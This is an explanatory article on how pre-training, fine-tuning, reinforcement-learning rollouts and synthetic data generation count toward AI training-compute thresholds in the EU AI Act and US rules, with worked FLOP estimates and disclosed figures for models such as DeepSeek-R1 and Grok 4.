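# Counting reinforcement-learning and fine-tuning compute toward AI training thresholds

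## What is training compute, and why do laws set thresholds in it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For notable models, it grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article. Lawmakers have begun to use training compute to decide which models carry extra legal duties. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its most heavily regulated class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models above that threshold must, for example, evaluate them for systemic risks and report serious incidents. A United States executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and several states later adopted the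 same number.

Compute thresholds were fairly easy to apply when one large training run accounted for almost all of the computation. Developers now also use a lot of compute in later stages of training, and companies retrain models that others built, so the threshold alone no longer determines which models a law covers.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the computer runs the tokens through the model layer by layer, multiplying by parameters and adding up the results, to produce a prediction, usually of the next token. During training, it compares the prediction with the actual next token and calculates the size of the error, called the loss. A backward pass then works back through the layers to calculate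 how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the cycle on new text. Running a finished model is called inference. It needs only forward passes, and the operations it takes are called inference compute.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. Article 3 of the AI Act defines it slightly more broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP is also the unit for the total number of these operations. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which differs from total FLOP as a car's speed differs from the distance it has travelled.

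One NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At peak speed, a thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs are well below peak speed. A 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, puts typical utilisation between 20% and 60%.

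### The estimate C ≈ 6PD

For a dense language model, in which every parameter is used to process every token, two figures give a good estimate of the total number of training operations.

Consider one parameter, w, somewhere in the model. In the forward pass the computer multiplies w by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum. That makes 2 operations per token. In the backward pass it needs two results. One is how the loss changes with w itself, so that training can adjust w. The other is how the loss changes with the incoming value, because the layer before needs that in order to continue the calculation. Each again takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass costs 4. With P parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is

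C ≈ (2 + 4) × P × D = 6PD.

The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. Its assumption that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass is still standard, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adopts it. The derivation also explains why freezing parameters, as some lighter forms of retraining do, saves only part of the compute. If a developer freezes a parameter w, the computer no longer has to work out how the loss changes with w, but the parameter still requires 4 operations per token instead of 6, as Erben and colleagues note.

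The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding statement of how the Commission reads the AI Act, work through a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

This is slightly below 10^23, the level above which the Commission treats a model that generates language as general-purpose, unless its abilities turn out to be narrow. Another model in the same annex has only 600 million parameters, but its total is higher, at 1.3 × 10^23, because it trained on 36 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many as the larger model. A model with 100 billion parameters would need roughly 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^25.

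The largest thing the formula leaves out is usually attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text the model processes at once gets longer. The omission hardly matters for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for which Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. It can matter for training on very long texts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* treats the omission as small when the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token inside the model) exceeds one twelfth of the text length in tokens. The European Commission repeats this test in a footnote but compares that twelfth with the number of parameters instead of the width. Any model with a billion parameters passes easily, so the footnote as written excludes almost no models.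 For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, P should be the number of active parameters.

### How developers build a model, stage by stage

A model's training starts with pre-training, a large run on broad data that gives the model its general capabilities. Developers often do smaller experimental runs beforehand. Post-training is all later training of the same model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues training on additional, usually narrower data, such as examples of good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout, and producing rollouts takes computation beyond that used to update the parameters.

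*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes one example, Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter dense model for programming. After pre-training, the team ran a stage it calls mid-training, on records of programs executing and software agents working on code. It then used supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and software engineering tasks whose results a computer can check. The team treats mid-training as separate from both pre-training and post-training. Other developers divide the work differently, and the mathematics of training doesn't determine where one stage ends.

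Much of the mid-training material was synthetic data, which is training data that an AI model generates. Two existing models, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, attempted repairs on real code repositories, and the team kept about 3 million of the resulting records. Training on the Code World Model data also counts as distillation in the broad sense, which means training one model on text written by another, usually larger, model. In the narrower technical sense, the second model learns to match the probabilities that the first assigns to each possible token. Synthetic data of this kind makes training compute harder to count, because 6PD for the model that learns from the data doesn't include the operations used to train the model that produced it or to generate the data.

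Developers continue to update a model after its release, often with more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, other people can train it further too. For example, Meta's team published Code World Model's parameters after mid-training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, under a licence for noncommercial research. Outside researchers can start from any of these three versions and add their own training stage. Companies do the same with commercial models where the licence allows it.

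### Why laws use compute as a trigger

The main argument for using compute as a legal trigger is that it correlates with capability. Researchers have measured regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used in a training run and the model's loss. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which larger runs show a clear trend towards lower loss. The relationship between loss and useful or dangerous abilities is less regular. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with performance aggregated over many tasks, though this still allows some prediction of benchmark results. They also report that compute does not reliably predict performance on an individual task. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives an example from the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, in which early models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic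 and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Compute's clearest advantage over other measures is probably that it can be estimated before training starts. A developer chooses P and D and reserves the chips beforehand, so it can calculate the total and a regulator can learn of the model before it exists. Capability tests require a trained model, and the number of users is known only after release. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate, and that the data centre's owner can check it without seeing the model's design or data. The European Commission values compute because it combines model size and amount of data into one number, so one threshold can cover both.

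Compute is also hard to reduce without weakening the model, if the design and training method stay the same. By contrast, a developer might well be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark while losing very little. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability every year. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion, which seems fair as a description of motive, but it affects a fixed threshold in much the same way.

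A threshold in FLOP is also roughly a threshold in money, so it spares university groups and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. These estimates are low because they assume a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an NVIDIA H100 chip, which Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic, and omit staff and all computation outside the final large run. The European Commission, in its published questions and answers, puts the cost of training at 10^25 in the tens of millions. The cost of reaching a fixed threshold will fall as chips improve, and the threshold will then cover smaller companies.

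Defenders of compute thresholds do not claim that compute measures risk. Compute is only loosely related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They want to use it as an initial filter. When a model crosses the threshold, the regulator should be alerted and the developer should have to evaluate the model, and the results should then decide which safeguards it needs. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess its systemic risks. Critics doubt that compute is good enough even for this. A filter is still much easier to justify than a measure of risk, since the developers of any harmless models it catches only have to do an evaluation and some paperwork.

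But for a threshold to work as a filter, the law must also specify which training stages count and whose compute to include. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then spends 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The model exceeds a threshold of 10^25 only if both stages count. If a second company then downloads the model and trains it with another 10^24, its own contribution is small, but the total for the model it offers is 1.2 × 10^25. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, and Heim and Koessler would have the law count only that run too. Recital 111 of the AI Act instead includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning along with pre-training.

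The thresholds differ in legal standing. The EU's 10^25 threshold is in Article 51 of the AI Act, while 10^23 appears only in the Commission's guidelines. President Trump revoked the American executive order when he took office.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it stands | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines | Non-binding; published 18 July 2025 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, Article 51 | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
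| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked |
| 10^26 | California, New York and Illinois | State laws, with different starting dates |

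## How much compute do reinforcement learning and fine-tuning use?

The estimate C ≈ 6PD assumes that the training text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate its training text, and the developer discards some of it. Each training token therefore takes more compute than in pre-training, although developers have usually trained on far fewer tokens. Published figures for post-training compute range from under 0.01% to over 100% of pre-training compute, and few of them are measurements.

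### One step of reinforcement learning

Much of the recent growth in post-training comes from reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, gives the settings for one with 32 billion parameters. In each training step, the model attempts 32 problems 16 times each, producing 512 rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens each.

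A program then scores the rollouts and compares each score with the average for the same problem. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and 4 of the 16 rollouts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right rollout is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. This difference is the rollout's advantage. The update makes the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the others less likely, and the next step starts from the changed model.

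If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the attempts contribute nothing to the update. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) filter out such problems in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, but generating the attempts has already used compute.

### Operations per token

Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2P operations, and training on it takes the usual 6P. A rollout token that the developer trains on once therefore costs

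2P + 6P = 8P,

a third more than a token in pre-training. If the developer keeps only a fraction k of the rollouts, the model has to generate 1/k tokens for each one it trains on, and the cost per trained token becomes

(2/k + 6)P.

If the developer keeps one rollout in four, reinforcement learning uses 14P FLOP per token trained on, where P is the number of parameters, and generation accounts for 8P of that. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 500 billion rollout tokens, the total would be 4 × 10^23 FLOP if the developer kept every rollout and 7 × 10^23 if it kept a quarter.

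Reusing rollouts lowers the compute per update. If the developer makes two updates from each rollout, each generated token takes 2P for generation and 12P for training. The total is 14P, or 7P per update, compared with 8P when each rollout is used once. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter recipe doesn't reuse rollouts. The model generates 8,192 at a time, and the training program splits them into 16 batches and uses each batch once.

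Other parts of a recipe add forward passes. DeepSeek keeps an older copy of the model and penalises the new one for drifting too far from it. Computing the older copy's probabilities takes another 2P per token, which brings the total to 10P. Khatri and colleagues leave this penalty out. Scoring can take almost no compute when a program only compares two numbers, but having a second model of the same size read and grade every rollout adds 2P per token. Tools add tokens because the model has to process whatever a search engine or code interpreter returns. Very long rollouts also add a lot of attention computation.

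Generating training data can also take far more compute than updating the model on it. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing itself, searched through many possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and training on that move took 10^11, a ratio of 540 to 1. In the simple recipe for language models, the ratio of generation to training is 1 to 3.

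### Why chip time overstates the operations

Developers who disclose anything usually report GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). Converting these into operations is harder for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. A model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory. This often takes longer than the arithmetic, so much of the chip's capacity is idle. Rollouts also differ in length, and chips that finish early may have to wait for the rest. Khatri and colleagues reduce this waiting by having one group of chips generate continuously while another does the updates, and by cutting off rollouts that run too long.

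In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of peak speed in pre-training and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1% to 10%, so the figure is uncertain. The difference in speed between pre-training and reinforcement learning greatly affects how much each counts toward a threshold in FLOP. If a developer divides its chip time equally between pre-training at 30% and reinforcement learning at 10%, reinforcement learning performs only a quarter of the operations.

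The two measures can differ widely, as a small project shows. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained to carry out long web searches. Its reinforcement learning took 100 steps with 16 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, or 12,800 rollouts. This used about 1,536 GPU-hours, or roughly seven minutes of chip time per rollout. Even if every rollout had 131,072 tokens, the maximum in the project's fine-tuning stage, 8P FLOP per token would give 9.4 × 10^15 FLOP per rollout, which an H100 at peak speed could do in about ten seconds. Attention over such long text could multiply that several times, but arithmetic would still not account for most of the seven minutes.

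### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek has published the most useful figures. R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning without fine-tuning it first, took 512 NVIDIA H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 itself took another 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $294,000. Both models start from DeepSeek-V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reports that training V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours. The post-training total is therefore about 5% of that, or less than 2% without R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero alone at 3.75% of pre-training.

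These numbers are well below an estimate that much of the policy literature had used. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts R1's reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of pre-training, based on an earlier calculation by Ege Erdil that assumed about 2 trillion generated tokens. Erben and colleagues cite the 20% as a sign that developers are moving compute into post-training. But even at full 16-bit speed, the disclosed 147,000 H800 hours come to only 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak, but the estimate would still require nearly 60% utilisation, which is not believable for reinforcement learning. At 5% to 20% of 16-bit peak, the disclosed hours give between 2.6 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so R1's reinforcement learning probably used between 1% and 4% as many operations.

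xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has made a much larger claim with much less detail. The announcement xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with over ten times more compute than before. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports the comparison as ten times what xAI spent on reinforcement learning for Grok 3. "Pretraining scale" could mean equal operations or equal chip time. If it means chip time, reinforcement learning might well have performed only a third as many operations as pre-training.

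Outside estimates don't settle the question. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's whole training used 246 million H100-hours and about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and warns that the xAI statements behind the H100-hours figure are often vague. The two estimates imply that the chips averaged about 57% of their 16-bit peak. That would be high for pre-training and very high for a run that spent much of its time on rollouts, so the FLOP total may be too high. But it would have to fall by a factor of five to put Grok 4 below the 10^26 threshold, so the uncertainty doesn't affect whether the model exceeds it.

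The clearest disclosure from 2026 comes from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that the company scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pre-trained model, and that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model. If so, pre-training was less than half of the total. This is a company's statement about its own product, and a ratio alone can't place a model above or below a threshold, because a small base model could have a very high post-training share and a total far under 10^25.

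All these shares count only the runs that produced a model. Developers also run experiments to choose the settings, and post-training seems to need many of them. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports supervised fine-tuning at four learning rates (the size of each parameter adjustment) in parallel, with 256 GPUs on each for 36 hours. One run used 9,216 GPU-hours and all four used 36,864. Supervised fine-tuning was therefore 0.7% of the total of about 1.4 million GPU-hours (the reported $2.75 million at $2 an hour) if only one run counts, or 2.7% if all four do. The gap between final runs and total compute is wider across whole companies. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the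 following year.

### Estimates for OpenAI's models

Outsiders have had to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning models from a chart that the company showed at the launch of o3. The chart plotted scores on a mathematics competition against training compute, with o3 at ten times the level of o1, which preceded it by four months. The presenters didn't explain the compute axis. Epoch AI argues that it must show reasoning training alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart had one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25%. A model with that little compute in total could hardly have solved any of the problems. The argument is convincing, but it gives only the ratio of reasoning-training compute between the two models.

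In an article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI guesses that o1's reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as the pre-training of GPT-4o, which it assumes was o1's base model. If both guesses are right and o3 had a similar base model, o3's reasoning training could have used almost as much compute as its pre-training. It could also have used far less, since 10% is only an upper limit.

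The same article puts the growth of reasoning compute at tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Starting from 1% of pre-training, two such increases would bring it level in six to ten months. After that it can't grow much faster than the developer's total supply of chips. Returns may slow it as well. Khatri and colleagues, whose experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, fitted a curve to the success rate of models as reinforcement learning continued. On a fixed model with fixed training data, the fraction of the possible gain that a run achieves with compute C is

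1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C_mid is the compute that achieves half the gain and B sets how steep the curve is. With B equal to 1, ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the gain, and everything beyond that buys the remaining 9%. The curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model predicted the second half closely. So developers can plan large runs with more confidence than before, but they need harder problems or larger models to keep benefiting from them.

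A shift to post-training probably reduced the total compute used to train GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, which would make it the first numbered GPT model to use less than the one before it. According to the article, most language models used around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training until about September 2024. Reasoning techniques then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In the article's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can match the result with $20 million and $2 million. Post-training rises from 1% of the total to 9%, although spending on it stays the same.

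According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had too little time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Post-training at that scale would have needed more experiments and more high-quality data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, particularly Anthropic, whose models were better at programming. This explanation is plausible, but Epoch AI inferred it from outside the company. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark. Epoch AI also limits the claim to the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

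| Model | Post-training compared with pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero | About 5% in GPU-hours | Company figures for hours |
| Grok 4 | "At pretraining scale" | Company statement; unit unclear |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Company statement |
| o1 | Probably under 10% | Outside estimate by Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 | Higher share than GPT-4.5; amount unknown | Outside inference by Epoch AI |

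### Fine-tuning by other companies

Most companies that adapt someone else's model use far less. Even NVIDIA's large project to build Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used only 140,000 H100-hours for its reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI converts this to roughly 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute Meta used for pre-training. The conversion assumes 30% utilisation, so the true share may be lower.

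Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had a much smaller reinforcement-learning stage. Epoch AI estimates that its 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, processed about 460 million tokens and used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, under 0.01% of pre-training compute. This estimate uses 6P per token, which omits generation. Including generation, at 8P per token, would raise it only to about 5 × 10^19. Both this model and NVIDIA's had first been fine-tuned on reasoning examples from other companies' models, Phi-4-reasoning on examples from OpenAI's o3-mini and NVIDIA's on examples from DeepSeek-R1. Their totals are low partly because those companies had already done some of the computation.

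Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also uses little compute compared with pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's own fine-tuning of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 used about 1% as much, though they had to guess the batch size. They also describe specialised fine-tuning of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that took about 2% of the original compute and raised its score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%.

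Research groups use even less compute. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports training an AI research assistant with 3 GPU-hours of fine-tuning and 750 of reinforcement learning, for about $1,700 in total. DeepScaleR, an open mathematics model, took 3,800 hours on older A100 chips, according to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026). If the chips ran at full speed throughout, that would be 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of 10^25.

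Some outside companies do considerably more training. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor first continued pre-training on data that emphasized code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor did the same for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A modification of this kind can't be assumed to use 1% of the original model's training compute just because most fine-tuning does.

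### When the counting rule changes a model's legal class

Counting post-training compute changes whether a model reaches a threshold T only if its pre-training compute is below T but above T/(1 + r), where r is the ratio of post-training to pre-training compute. If r is 5% and T is 10^25, that range runs from about 9.5 × 10^24 to 10^25. Very few models will fall within it, and it is narrower than the error in most compute estimates. If post-training compute equals pre-training compute, the range starts at 5 × 10^24. If models' pre-training compute were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, counting post-training would change the classification of about 2% of models between 10^24 and 10^25 when r is 5%, and about 30% when r is 100%.

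Outsiders often can't tell whether a particular model is one of these. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and it considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 probable. That range spans the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws, and how much of the total was post-training is a further uncertainty.

With heavy reinforcement learning, the treatment of rollouts can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and another 6 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, keeping one rollout in four. Of the reinforcement-learning compute, generation accounts for 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and updates for 2.6 × 10^24. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP if everything counts, which is above the EU threshold, but 8.6 × 10^24 if generation is excluded, which is below it.

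## What counts toward the EU threshold of 10^25 operations?

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has them once "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act explains what "cumulative" covers only in recital 111, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties of their own. According to the recital, the total includes computation for activities meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

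These examples settle whether the main stages count. A developer close to the threshold also needs to know whether to count compute spent on generated data it discarded, failed runs, other models that helped with the training, and updates after release. The Commission answers most of these questions in an annex to its guidelines. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. A provider (the company or other body legally responsible for a model on the EU market) therefore takes a legal risk if it counts differently.

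The current official version of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models. These dates are probably mistakes, because the criteria it describes are those of the 2025 text.

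### What the Commission includes

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". It considers a complete list impossible because training methods change quickly, but it names some items.

Computation that contributes directly to parameter updates most clearly counts toward the threshold. This covers pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and every other stage that changes the model's parameters, whatever its purpose. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore counts under the annex, although a developer might argue that its aim differs from that of the activities in the recital, which are intended to enhance capabilities. Erben and colleagues also advise against exempting safety training, since it is often hard to separate from capability training and can make a model more capable.

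Providers must also count the forward passes that generated any synthetic data in the training set, if the data is not publicly accessible. The compute used to generate discarded data counts too. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

This can add up to a lot. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates 4 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps 1 trillion to train a new model with 100 billion parameters. At 2 operations per parameter and token, generating the data takes

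2 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP,

almost a third of the threshold. Training the new model on the trillion tokens takes only 6 × 10^23.

The wording doesn't limit this rule to data that the provider generated itself. A company that trains on private text from another company's model would also have to count the forward passes that generated it. To do so, it might have to estimate how many parameters that model has and how much output the other company discarded.

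If a provider merges the parameters of several models, for example by averaging them, or starts training from existing parameters, the compute used to produce those parameters counts toward the threshold. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each are both below the threshold, but merging them brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it, even though averaging the parameters takes almost no computation.

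### What the Commission leaves out

The annex also lists compute that providers need not count, and the European Commission notes that this list may change as technology develops.

Compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count if the data is publicly accessible, because such data may be indistinguishable from everything else on the internet. In the example above, the developer could remove some or all of the 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP from its total by publishing the data. It is unclear whether publishing the trillion tokens it kept would be enough, or whether it would also have to publish the other 3 trillion. Few companies are likely to give competitors a dataset of that quality just to lower their total, but a company that already publishes its data can exclude this compute without doing anything more.

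Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, don't count either if they are purely diagnostic. Research also doesn't count if it improves the model only through what people learn from it. The Commission's examples are failed experiments in generating synthetic data and exploratory projects that lead to better training techniques. The exclusion for research is probably the largest, since Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs used less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

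The exclusion for failed experiments is the hardest to separate from the rule on discarded data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, but if the whole batch turns out to be useless, none of it does. Suppose a developer tries ten ways of generating data and trains on the output of the best. It could call the other nine failed experiments, but an official could call their output discarded data, since the developer had to try all ten to find the best one. The Commission's reasoning in the 100-sample example supports the official, while its wording on failed experiments supports the developer.

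The compute used to train the parent model in distillation does not count either. A provider could train a parent with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and distil it into a model with a total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the smaller model would not meet the presumption. But if the parent writes private training text for the smaller model, its forward passes count as synthetic data generation. If the smaller model instead learns to match the parent's probabilities, the parent processes the training text without writing any. The annex does not list this compute, but it clearly contributes to the smaller model's capabilities, so the general rule would include it.

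Providers may also leave out the training of auxiliary models. The Commission's examples are reward models, which score another model's outputs, and value functions, which predict the score that an unfinished attempt will receive. The Commission says the exclusions for parent and auxiliary models apply "whether or not" the other model "coincides with the concerned model". This probably means that using a model as its own teacher doesn't make its training count twice. Read literally, it would let a provider leave out all of a model's pre-training if the model served as its own distillation parent, but that can't be the intention, because the annex also requires providers to include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

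The last exclusion is for repeated calculations. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, which take up a lot of memory, so many training programs delete them and calculate them again when needed. Recalculating everything takes another forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter and token, which would add 3 × 10^24 operations to a training run of 9 × 10^24. Because these repeated operations don't count, two developers that train the same model on the same data get the same total even if one has less memory.

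### Why reinforcement learning counts

The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but its rules cover both the parameter updates and the rollouts. The updates count because they change the model's parameters. Rollouts are text that a model generates for training, so they fall under the rule on private synthetic data, even if the developer discards them. Even if a rollout isn't considered "data", generating it contributes to the model's capabilities, which is all the general rule requires. The annex also exempts the training of reward models and value functions, which are standard parts of reinforcement learning. There would be little reason to exempt that training if the rest of the process didn't count.

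Consider a dense model with 100 billion parameters. The provider pre-trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (15 × 10^12) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

It then generates 1.4 trillion rollout tokens and trains on each of them once. The updates take 6 × 10^11 × (1.4 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which brings the total to 9.84 × 10^24, just below the threshold, before counting rollout generation. Generating the rollouts takes another 2 × 10^11 × (1.4 × 10^12) = 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.01 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

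With this amount of pre-training, a model that generates between 1.25 trillion and 1.67 trillion rollout tokens crosses the threshold only if generation counts. With fewer tokens, it stays under the threshold either way. With more, the updates take it over the threshold even if generation doesn't count. All of these margins are small compared with the 30% error the Commission accepts in an estimate.

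It is less clear whether running a reward model during training counts. The annex excludes training a reward model but has no entry for the forward passes in which the model scores rollouts. The better reading is that these passes count, because the scores determine how the parameters change. A provider could argue that scoring is a form of evaluation, but the exemption covers only purely diagnostic evaluations. If the provider in the example used only 1.2 trillion rollout tokens, its total would be 9.96 × 10^24 FLOP without the scoring. A reward model of the same size that processed every token would add 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.02 × 10^25.

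The exemption for public data also fits reinforcement learning badly. Its wording would let a developer stop counting the compute used to generate rollouts by publishing them. The Commission made the exemption because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text. That reason doesn't apply to rollouts, since the developer generated them itself and knows what they are.

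### The narrower count for other models

The European Commission uses "training compute" in two senses. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, providers use the broad total described above. For a model without systemic risk, training compute means only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Providers compare this narrower count with 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's level for general-purpose models.

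In practice, a provider calculates a separate total for each threshold, so it doesn't need to know the model's class before choosing how to count. Suppose a small language model takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP for parameter updates and another 4 × 10^22 for generating private training text. Its broad total is 1.2 × 10^23, which is compared only with 10^25. Its narrow total is 8 × 10^22, so the model is below the level for general-purpose models.

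This spares small developers from tracking where all their data came from, but it leaves some doubt about whether rollouts count, because "directly" can be read strictly or loosely. The strict reading counts only the forward and backward passes of the update itself. The loose reading also counts rollouts, since the next update can't happen without new ones, and Erben and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for a category that includes them. The strict reading fits the guidelines better, because the Commission discusses data generation separately and only when explaining the broad total.

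### The Joint Research Centre study's scheme

The Commission had advice on this question from a pool of outside experts, who included Erben and colleagues. Their study proposes counting by default all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final model. For doubtful cases, it offers two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for that model which depend on the model's current state?

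The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question is meant to separate work that is useful only for training one model from work that other developers could reuse. Ordinary datasets are reusable, so the compute used to produce them doesn't count, even if a model generated them.

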